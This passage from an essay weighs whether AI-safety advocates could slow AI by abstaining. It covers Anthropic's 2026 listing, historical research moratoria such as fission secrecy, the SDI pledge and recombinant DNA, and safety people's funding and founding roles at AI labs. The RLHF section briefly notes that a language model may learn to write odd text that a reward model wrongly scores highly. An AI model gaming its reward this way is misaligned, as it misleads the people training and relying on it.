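Investors' worries about profit had already lowered Anthropic's price much further than a boycott by a small community could. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates after hearing more about its finances, and again after technology shares fell, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Anthropic still listed, and its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the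 first day. A company that can list successfully after losing more than a third of its expected value is unlikely to change its plans because of a boycott that lowers its value by 3 per cent.

Anthropic raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately to other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such investors can profit from selling to Anthropic as well as from owning its shares. For example, when Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). A moral appeal to avoid AI shares would have to overcome that commercial interest.

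Index funds buy shares in every company on a list rather than choosing companies individually. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that they would buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Many people who have never thought about investing in AI will therefore own a little of Anthropic through their pensions. Someone who wants to abstain would have to find a fund that excludes it.

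Anthropic also depends less on investors than it used to. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and Israel National News reports that it spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing over the same period. It has other large costs, including salaries, but customers now bring in enough to pay for a great deal of research. Someone who refuses to buy the shares but pays for Claude every month funds the company more directly than someone who buys shares from another investor.

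Selling shares also means giving up a vote, usually to someone less worried about AI. Shareholders who keep their shares can press the company to be more careful. A small group can't win a vote by itself, but it can appeal to large funds that own shares in thousands of companies. Such a fund might lose more from an AI disaster than it would gain from Anthropic finishing a model six months sooner. At Anthropic, a campaign would also have to contend with Amodei and his six co-founders, who together own about 10 per cent of the company.

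The listing could make it easier for some employees to leave. It is likely to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. People with savings can better afford to give up a salary for their principles, but they can also afford to start AI companies. OpenAI may list as early as 2027, which would give its staff the same freedom.

### The first investors in a young company

A company with no product or revenue is in a much weaker position because it can't sell shares on a stock exchange and may know only a handful of people who would consider investing. If they refuse, it may find no other buyer at any price, so the formula for listed shares does not apply.

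In a hypothetical case, a new AI company has ten potential first investors and needs only one. Two belong to the safety community and believe human-level AI is possible, so each has a 60 per cent chance of investing. The other eight think the idea is absurd, and each has a 5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the company has an 89 per cent chance of finding an investor. If the two from the safety community refuse to invest, that chance falls to 34 per cent.

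Now suppose that the other eight believe in the technology and each has a 30 per cent chance of investing. The company's chance of success is 99 per cent if the sympathetic pair are willing and 94 per cent if they abstain. Their refusal mattered in the first case because so few others would have invested, not because of the size of their cheque.

The years before the leading AI companies existed resemble the first case. Even then, a refusal might only have delayed the founders for some months while they looked for someone else. By 2026, when new laboratories could raise billions before they had anything to sell, the industry looked much more like the second case.

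Besides supplying money, early investors may sit on the board, help recruit staff and introduce the founders to later investors, who often treat a respected backer as a sign that a company is worth considering. Someone who declines to invest withholds all of this, but also gives up the chance to influence the company while it is small.

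## Scientists who refused or suspended research outside AI

Scientists in other fields have sometimes refused or suspended research because they feared where it would lead. These choices are closer to abstention from AI than sudden deaths and political dismissals are, but they are harder to learn from because there is rarely a similar field where everyone kept working to compare them with. The five cases below run from 1939 to 2026. The closest parallel is the boycott of American missile-defence research in the 1980s, when thousands of people publicly refused to work on a well-funded and popular programme.

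### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, realised that if each split released two or more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He feared that Germany would build one first. In February 1939 he began asking physicists who were measuring these neutrons in America and France not to publish their results.

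Only a handful of groups could measure the neutrons released by fission. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back his results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, did not agree, and his group reported in March that fission released neutrons. In April he told the Americans that their request for secrecy had come too late, because the press had already carried related results. Fermi and Szilard then published too. Later that month the Paris group estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons. Within days, scientists in two German cities had written to their government about the possibilities of fission, and officials in Berlin held a first meeting on uranium research before the end of the month.

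This first attempt at secrecy lasted about two months, and there is no sign that it delayed anything. It needed everyone's agreement, and a single group ended it, much as Bostrom and colleagues' model of unilateral action would predict.

Physicists tried again in 1940, when the war had made secrecy easier to defend. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to postpone publication. Grace suggests that AI researchers could use a similar scheme, in which a journal checks a result and records who found it first but does not publish the details. Researchers would lose less by withholding their work if they still got credit for it.

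But the American physicists withheld only their papers and carried on with the research. Their secrecy could slow Germany but not the United States, which built the first atomic bombs in 1945. Similarly, if an AI researcher keeps a discovery inside one company, rivals may take longer to find it, but the company can use it at once.

The secrecy may have mattered most for graphite. The reactor Fermi was planning needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. His measurements in 1940 suggested that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured German graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. If Fermi had published, German physicists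 might have noticed the mistake.

Historians dispute how much difference the secrecy made. Some German scientists already suspected impurities in the graphite, and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. In 1942 German officials decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale because they did not expect it to be ready in time to be used in the war. Secrecy may therefore have delayed a German reactor, but it is much less clear that it delayed a German bomb.

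Withholding papers on fission also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying such papers. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### The pledge against Star Wars research

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), covered lasers, particle beams, interceptor rockets and the computers to direct them. Critics called it Star Wars. In the autumn of 1984 its managers set up an office to fund speculative research, mainly at universities.

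David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell University, began circulating a petition against Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding in mid-1985. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same, Physics Today reported. John Kogut and Michael Weissman had started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the four began working together. They eventually collected about 7,200 signatures, according to Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999).

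The organisers wanted to influence Congress as well as withhold labour. Kogut said that if they could slow the programme's growth, Congress would have time to reassess it and would then scrap it (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's \`star wars'*). In a version of the pledge published by the American Physical Society (APS), the signers argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to the programme and help it win votes.

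They had good reason to think so. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that dealt with universities, had told researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. He later denied that his office existed partly to win support on campuses, calling the idea "absolute garbage", according to Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

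By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments (Los Angeles Times, *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, 1986). The share was higher at Illinois, where 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985, according to Physics Today. At Princeton, organisers claimed that 75 per cent of the physics faculty and 60 per cent of the mathematicians had signed (NZPA-Reuter, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*).

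These shares are far above the level, about a quarter, at which a committed minority changed the names in Centola and colleagues' experiment. Refusal had become normal in academic physics, but most of the people the programme needed were not academic physicists.

Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields irrelevant to SDI and that the pledge would have no impact. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* that very little SDI research was basic research and that he believed few engineers had signed.

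Both men had reason to play down the boycott, but other evidence supports them. The Illinois petition had made less progress among engineers than the one at Cornell. Even at Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, according to an estimate by the head of electrical engineering reported in Physics Today.

### Who was willing to refuse

Physicists objected to SDI partly because they thought it would not work. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that the idea of a foolproof missile defence insulted his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their morals. People who abstain from AI usually worry that the technology will work too well, so they are asking colleagues to give up research that may succeed, which is harder for a scientist than giving up research they expect to fail.

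Many physicists who opposed SDI had no objection in principle to the kind of research that the pledge ruled out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against the programme, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today reported that the respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent.

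Refusing money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was easiest for people who had other funding. A professor who signed the pledge to refuse it gave up a possible grant, while an engineer at a weapons laboratory might have had to resign. A second petition, circulated in government and industrial laboratories, therefore did not ask anyone to refuse funds. Its sponsors, who included several Nobel laureates, asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. By October 1986 it had more than 2,000 signatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

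Few people seem to have resigned. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had worked on missile defence since 1966, left a major SDI contractor in February 1987 to criticise the programme in public. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, he wrote that he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for this reason. So the programme could do without the potential applicants it lost at universities, and it kept nearly all the staff who were building its hardware.

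Professors did take some risk. The Pentagon controlled 73 per cent of federal research and development money, according to a lobbyist for the American Physical Society. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, told senators that he was not particularly interested in giving the department's money to people who openly rejected its aims, even for basic research. Physics Today reported both remarks and noted that the military was funding a growing share of physics even as more physicists signed petitions.

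Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. Some Cornell protesters at first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. A vice-president there believed they dropped the idea because judging research by its politics would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent.

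### Who took the money instead

The programme had far more applicants than it could fund. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the division working with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and had enough money for a tenth of them. Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

The boycott could have slowed SDI's research even though SDI filled every place, because if the best physicists refused, it may have had to accept weaker proposals. But the 3,000 proposals arrived when the boycott was already well known, so the managers could still choose the best tenth of a large pool.

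Much of the university interest in SDI came from institutions with less prestige to lose. According to a study by the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit research group, they received $205 million from the programme between 1983 and 1986, and Texas Tech, Auburn, the State University of New York and Utah's public universities came to depend heavily on it. *Where the Star Wars Dollars Go* (1987), the Los Angeles Times' review of the study, adds that industrial contractors received the vast majority of SDI money.

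Even at Cornell, where the pledge began, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Charles writes that for Shealy, SDI was a way to pay for his research and had little to do with shooting down missiles. Researchers like him are hard to recruit to a boycott because they can see their work as useful regardless of the sponsor's goals.

Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that by November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in at least 30 British university departments had signed their own pledge. Britain had nevertheless won £25.7 million in SDI contracts by that autumn. Of this, £8 million went to government laboratories, whose staff the pledge's organisers had not canvassed.

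These figures allow an estimate of how much delay the withheld labour could have caused. Congress voted about $4.7 billion for SDI in the fiscal years 1985 and 1986 alone, so the $205 million that universities received was less than 5 per cent of the total. Suppose every university had refused, the programme had lost 5 per cent of its research effort, and ten years of work remained at a constant rate. In the simple model of delay, with λ at 0.5, the programme would have finished about three months late. If other people had replaced nine-tenths of the missing work, the delay would have been about nine days.

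### Why the programme shrank

Congress could do much more damage to SDI than the professors who refused to work on it. The table compares, in billions of dollars, what the Pentagon and the Department of Energy had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech, what they requested for SDI, and what Congress voted. The figures come from *SDI*, a January 1987 article in Physics Today.

| Fiscal year | Planned before SDI | Requested for SDI | Voted by Congress |
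|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 |

SDI grew quickly throughout the boycott, but more slowly than its managers wanted. Over the three years, Congress approved 72 per cent of the money the government requested. That was still almost 30 per cent more than in the earlier plans, and annual spending more than doubled.

The shortfall delayed research. Managers shelved space-based lasers and cut back work on electromagnetic guns. Staff for three Democratic senators counted almost half of SDI's projects as restructured or reduced. The head of SDI had told Congress that even a $1 billion cut in the 1987 request would delay the decision on whether to build a missile shield, and Congress cut almost twice that much. He may have exaggerated the effect, since he was trying to protect his budget.

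It is much harder to show that the pledge caused the cuts. In an essay for The Scientist, Kogut claimed that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). In May 1986, the same month the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures, 49 senators, including nine Republicans, signed a letter complaining that SDI's budget was growing faster than its technology. The same technical criticisms may have prompted both the pledge and the letter, since the scientists and the senators had both read them.

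Congress also had its own reasons. The government was short of money, and software experts doubted anyone could write a program that would work perfectly in its first battle. Some SDI officials expected the system to need up to 2,000 space-shuttle launches, but NASA hoped to manage 16 a year. Some conservatives wanted a working system by the end of the 1980s, so they pressed for simpler, mostly ground-based technology first and defences in space later. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the programme was losing momentum mainly for political reasons, but also for technological, strategic and financial ones.

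Even so, a small political effect would have outweighed everything the signers withheld from the laboratories. Between 1985 and 1987, Congress voted about $3.2 billion less for SDI than the government requested. If the pledge accounted for a tenth of that, it cost SDI around $320 million, 1.5 times the value of all the university contracts from 1983 to 1986.

Wright described the benefit more modestly than Kogut did. In a Union of Concerned Scientists podcast (2019), he recalled that the boycott attracted attention because it was such a strong statement, and that the press coverage gave its organisers a forum to explain their technical objections. *Discursive Choices*, a paper on the boycott, treats it as a social movement whose members moved between scientific and political arguments. Refusing money made the scientists' arguments more newsworthy, and they might have achieved less by publishing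 the same objections without giving anything up.

The pledge also made people less willing to defend SDI in public. A rival group that supported SDI had gathered only about 90 scientists by mid-1986. MIT's president said the university would not let the programme use it as a political endorsement, and Cornell required applicants to tell SDI that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity. But both universities continued to accept SDI research.

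Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led theoretical work on the atomic bomb, predicted that aerospace companies' desire for contracts would make SDI "an unstoppable juggernaut", but he was wrong. In September 1989 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to limit the programme's funding, and observers expected the vote to lead to its first cut, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defence secretary, declared the Star Wars era over and gave priority to defending troops against short-range missiles.

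By then the government had spent over $30 billion on SDI without fielding a single system, according to the GAO (1993), the auditing office of Congress. Aspin attributed the programme's end to the collapse of the Soviet Union. A former director of SDI replied that the programme had helped to cause that collapse, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus* reported, but neither man credited the physicists with ending the programme.

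If the signers were right about the technology, nobody was close to building a working shield, so their refusal could not have delayed one by much. AI developers already sell products that work, and their customers help pay for the next ones. A sceptical legislature could cut SDI's budget, but it would have to pass a law to cut off a profitable company's income.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists achieved a more complete halt in 1974, when those with the most to gain from a new technique asked everyone to pause its use. Researchers in California had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some of them worried that they might accidentally create dangerous microbes.

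In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the risks better. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the development of the technique for copying genes in bacteria. Other laboratories could have continued the experiments, and some would soon have had the skill to overtake Berg, Cohen and Boyer, but there is no well-known case of a laboratory continuing.

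Around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments, and that the riskiest experiments should stay on hold. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, turned this approach into rules for its grant-holders.

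Scientists had a reason to follow the NIH rules even if they thought the danger was imaginary, because a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Private companies did not have to follow the rules in the same way. This difference affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978, a Harvard team had to take part of its work to a high-security laboratory in England, while Genentech, a young company, used synthetic DNA that fell outside the strictest rules. Genentech succeeded that year, and its insulin reached patients in 1982.

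The moratorium clearly delayed particular experiments by some months, and the later rules slowed particular teams, but it is much harder to show that any medical product arrived later. Grace reasonably lists recombinant DNA among the valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety, but a drug made with the technique was on sale within eight years of the letter. Experience suggested that most of the feared accidents were unlikely, and the NIH relaxed its rules. James Watson, one of the letter's eleven signers, soon considered the moratorium an overreaction.

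The signers also gave up relatively little. They asked for a pause that would end once they had agreed on precautions, and they could do other research in the meantime. A norm against advancing AI until someone solves the problem of controlling it has no comparable endpoint, and could require a researcher to give up an entire career.

### H5N1 influenza

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in controversial research on H5N1 bird flu, which critics feared could start a pandemic through an accident or misuse. The signatories included the leaders of the two laboratories at the centre of the argument and the heads of many other influenza groups. Few other people had the training, secure buildings and permits to take over the work quickly.

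The pause lasted about a year, because governments needed longer than 60 days to decide on their rules. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that scientists in countries that had not yet decided on rules should keep waiting, as should anyone whose work depended on American grants. The United States announced its funding conditions the following month.

In October 2014 the American government, the leading researchers' main funder, stopped paying for a wider class of risky research on influenza and two other viruses. It lifted the restriction in December 2017, after more than three years, compared with one year for the earlier voluntary pause by nearly all of those researchers.

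The suspended projects clearly lost time, but it is hard to say how much the pause delayed the field's findings. Researchers could still analyse earlier results and plan their next studies. The pause did not cover publication, and both disputed papers appeared in 2012.

No company was waiting to sell the results, and no army openly wanted them. A researcher who joined the pause might lose a year's lead over a rival laboratory, but most of the rivals had stopped too. A frontier AI developer that paused for a year could lose customers to companies that never agreed to stop.

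### Mirror life

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. Some synthetic biologists had hoped to create one, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs.

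Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, was one of the scientists who had hoped to create a mirror bacterium, but she gave up the goal after discussing the dangers with experts in immunology and ecology. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*. They feared that immune systems might not recognise a mirror bacterium and that it could spread widely through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

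The scientists abstained unusually early, when they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort. So few laboratories were working toward one that a handful of people could end a substantial share of the world's work on it by quitting. Anyone who wanted to continue would have needed rare skills and a patient funder.

The scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses and cannot reproduce. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how close to a living cell permitted work should come. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, for example, could help chemists produce drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. Interpretability research raises the same difficulty in AI, because it is useful in itself but could also help developers build transformative AI.

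By 2026 nobody could tell whether the warning had delayed anything. If the scientists' own estimate was right, nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by then even without the warning. A better test will come once many laboratories are able to make one.

### Where restraint held

The cases differ most in who was left to carry on. The table treats the two attempts at secrecy about fission separately.

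| Case | Who could carry on | How long restraint held | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A leading group in Paris | About two months | None |
| Fission, from 1940 | American teams, in secret | Through the war | Possible for a German reactor |
| SDI | Industry and thousands of applicants | Through the late 1980s | Budget cuts slowed projects, but the pledge's part in them is unknown |
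| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | About seven months, then rules | Months for some experiments |
| H5N1 | Very few laboratories | About a year | About a year for some projects |
| Mirror life | Very few laboratories | Since 2024 | Too early to tell |

Nearly all the biologists who could do the work agreed to the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative were a majority in many physics departments, but the programme hired mostly from elsewhere. In 1939 Szilard persuaded nearly all the physicists he needed outside Germany to withhold their fission results, and that was not enough. The share that matters is the share of people able to continue the work, but a petition can easily measure support in a more sympathetic group instead.

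Funders also took the biologists' side. The NIH made precautions a condition of its grants, and the American government withheld funding for influenza research after the voluntary pause had ended. SDI's funder was the organisation that the physicists were trying to stop, so it had good reason to recruit replacements. AI researchers who abstain face funders like SDI's, since investors and technology companies want the work to continue.

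Demand was weak in all three biological cases when restraint began. Nobody was yet earning much from recombinant DNA in 1974, and there was no market for a mirror bacterium in 2024. Governments, by contrast, were willing to spend billions on atomic bombs and missile defences. Demand for AI is both commercial and military, so the biological cases are a poor guide to what a few hundred AI researchers could achieve today, though a better one to what they could have achieved before AI companies had products to sell.

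These conditions tend to occur together, so five cases can't show which of them matters most. Researchers may agree to stop more readily because no one is offering them a fortune to continue, and funders may support a pause because the researchers themselves asked for it. It also helped the biologists that they asked only for short pauses or for one narrow goal to stay off limits, while people who abstain from AI want colleagues to leave most of a field alone indefinitely.

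The record probably makes restraint look more successful than it is. When a scientist quietly turns down a project and a colleague takes it over, historians usually have no declaration to find. Suppose scientists have made 50 serious attempts at restraint and 5 succeeded. If historians know about all 5 successes but only 5 of the 45 failures, restraint will seem to work half the time when it works one time in ten.

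Some successes may be missing too. Grace argues that people leave many valuable technologies undeveloped without any dramatic campaign. She notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. But that delay came from neglect. A public refusal may instead draw attention to an idea that others had overlooked, as the silence of the American journals did for Flerov.

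Most of the deliberate restraint on Grace's list also involved regulators. In one of her examples, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterial infection, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Such a ban can last for decades because it binds researchers who disagree with it. None of the voluntary pauses in biology lasted much more than a year before funders or formal rules took over.

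## What safety-minded people contributed to the leading AI companies

Many people who feared advanced AI helped to found, staff and finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that led the AI boom of the 2020s. If their work and money brought transformative AI closer, withholding them would have delayed it by a similar amount. Their record is therefore the best evidence of how much delay a small community could have caused by abstaining when the field was young.

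### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that developers who get close to superintelligence might do best to pause and ask the world's leading mathematicians to work out what the system can do. Scott Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, so that nobody would have to race.

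Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to safety research, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. His fund missed the first round, joined two later ones and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, although people sometimes describe him and the technology investor Peter Thiel as its original backers. Tallinn corrected one such account in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Other investors could probably have replaced his small stake. Legg and Hassabis would have been much harder to replace, because few people in 2010 would have started a company to build human-level AI.

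### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. A month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people and making safety a basic requirement. He suggested Dustin Moskovitz, later an early backer of Anthropic, as one of five people who would control the technology. The messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

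Altman had thus considered and rejected the case for abstention before OpenAI existed. A norm against founding AI companies would probably not have stopped him, but it might have discouraged some recruits from joining, and he needed recruits most. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory.

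People who will give up most of their pay for a mission are hard to find, so OpenAI could have struggled if a few of them had refused to join. But researchers with offers from DeepMind and Facebook would presumably have done AI research there instead, so the field would have lost a company that pursued general AI but little of their labour.

Money was less of a constraint. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. The donors never gave that much. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and the other donors gave more than $90 million.

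### The $30 million grant

The safety community's best-known donation to OpenAI came from Open Philanthropy in March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI's launch. Open Philanthropy paid $10 million a year for three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the benefits would come mainly from this partnership and less from the money. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

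Open Philanthropy wanted influence at a company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by offering general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. At the time, most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

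Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it harder to treat Open Philanthropy as an outside judge of OpenAI, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from Open Philanthropy's grant. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other grants for AI safety combined, so young people who trusted Open Philanthropy would take it as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. He considered the money itself nominal, at 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. But if OpenAI's later figure for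 other donors includes the grant, as it presumably does, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of everything the non-profit actually received.

A defender of the grant, who had reviewed the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky, thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funding round a little before 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down by giving someone cautious a voice on the board.

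A critic replied that this kind of research is a gamble, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance of winning each time. A win stands for a model impressive enough to attract the next investors. With $105 million to spend on draws, OpenAI would have had about a 65 per cent chance of at least one win. Adding the $30 million grant would have raised that to 74 per cent. In this example, the grant makes a real difference only if OpenAI could not have found the money elsewhere, and Musk had promised to make up any shortfall.

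Karnofsky later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He called the claim that OpenAI had done more harm than good highly debatable. He also said that people should judge the grant separately from the company, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

The seat gave Karnofsky formal power. After Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed him as one of four directors. What he achieved is harder to establish, partly because board discussions are confidential. Some supporters considered the grant vindicated in 2023, when OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the computing it had already secured, over four years. But if OpenAI's supply grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing used to train leading models had been doing, that fifth would be less than 0.1 per cent of its supply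 four years later.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with at least nine former colleagues, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, $124 million, that May. It said its team had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get bigger.

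Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million, when Anthropic had around 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it, and Tallinn invested again. About $500 million came from FTX, which went bankrupt that November.

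FTX alone therefore supplied about 70 per cent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds. This is the strongest case that refusing to invest could have slowed a frontier developer. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few investors would have put half a billion dollars into a company with 40 staff and no product. Without FTX, Anthropic might have trained smaller models in 2022, or sold a stake to a large technology company sooner. It would probably have found money in 2023, when investors wanted a rival to OpenAI. By April of that year it was seeking $5 billion.

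### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers also contributed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that helped make chatbots useful. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can then write fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. RLHF trains the model to give answers that people like.

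First, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of two points means about an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's actual choices. The language model then writes many new answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it could otherwise learn to write odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

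Paul Christiano had been writing about training AI systems with human feedback since 2015 because he wanted them to do what people intend even when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. He joined OpenAI in 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people straight away instead of simulated feedback. Their first project worked surprisingly well. By 2019 a team led by Geoffrey Irving had applied the method to language models. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, then left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

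### Christiano's defence and Habryka's criticism

Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argues that safety researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters keep hating taxes.

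He thinks somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, and that other methods worked nearly as well. Holding it back would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, so investment would have started later but grown faster. His rough guess is that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimates that he contributed a few tenths of a per cent of progress over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

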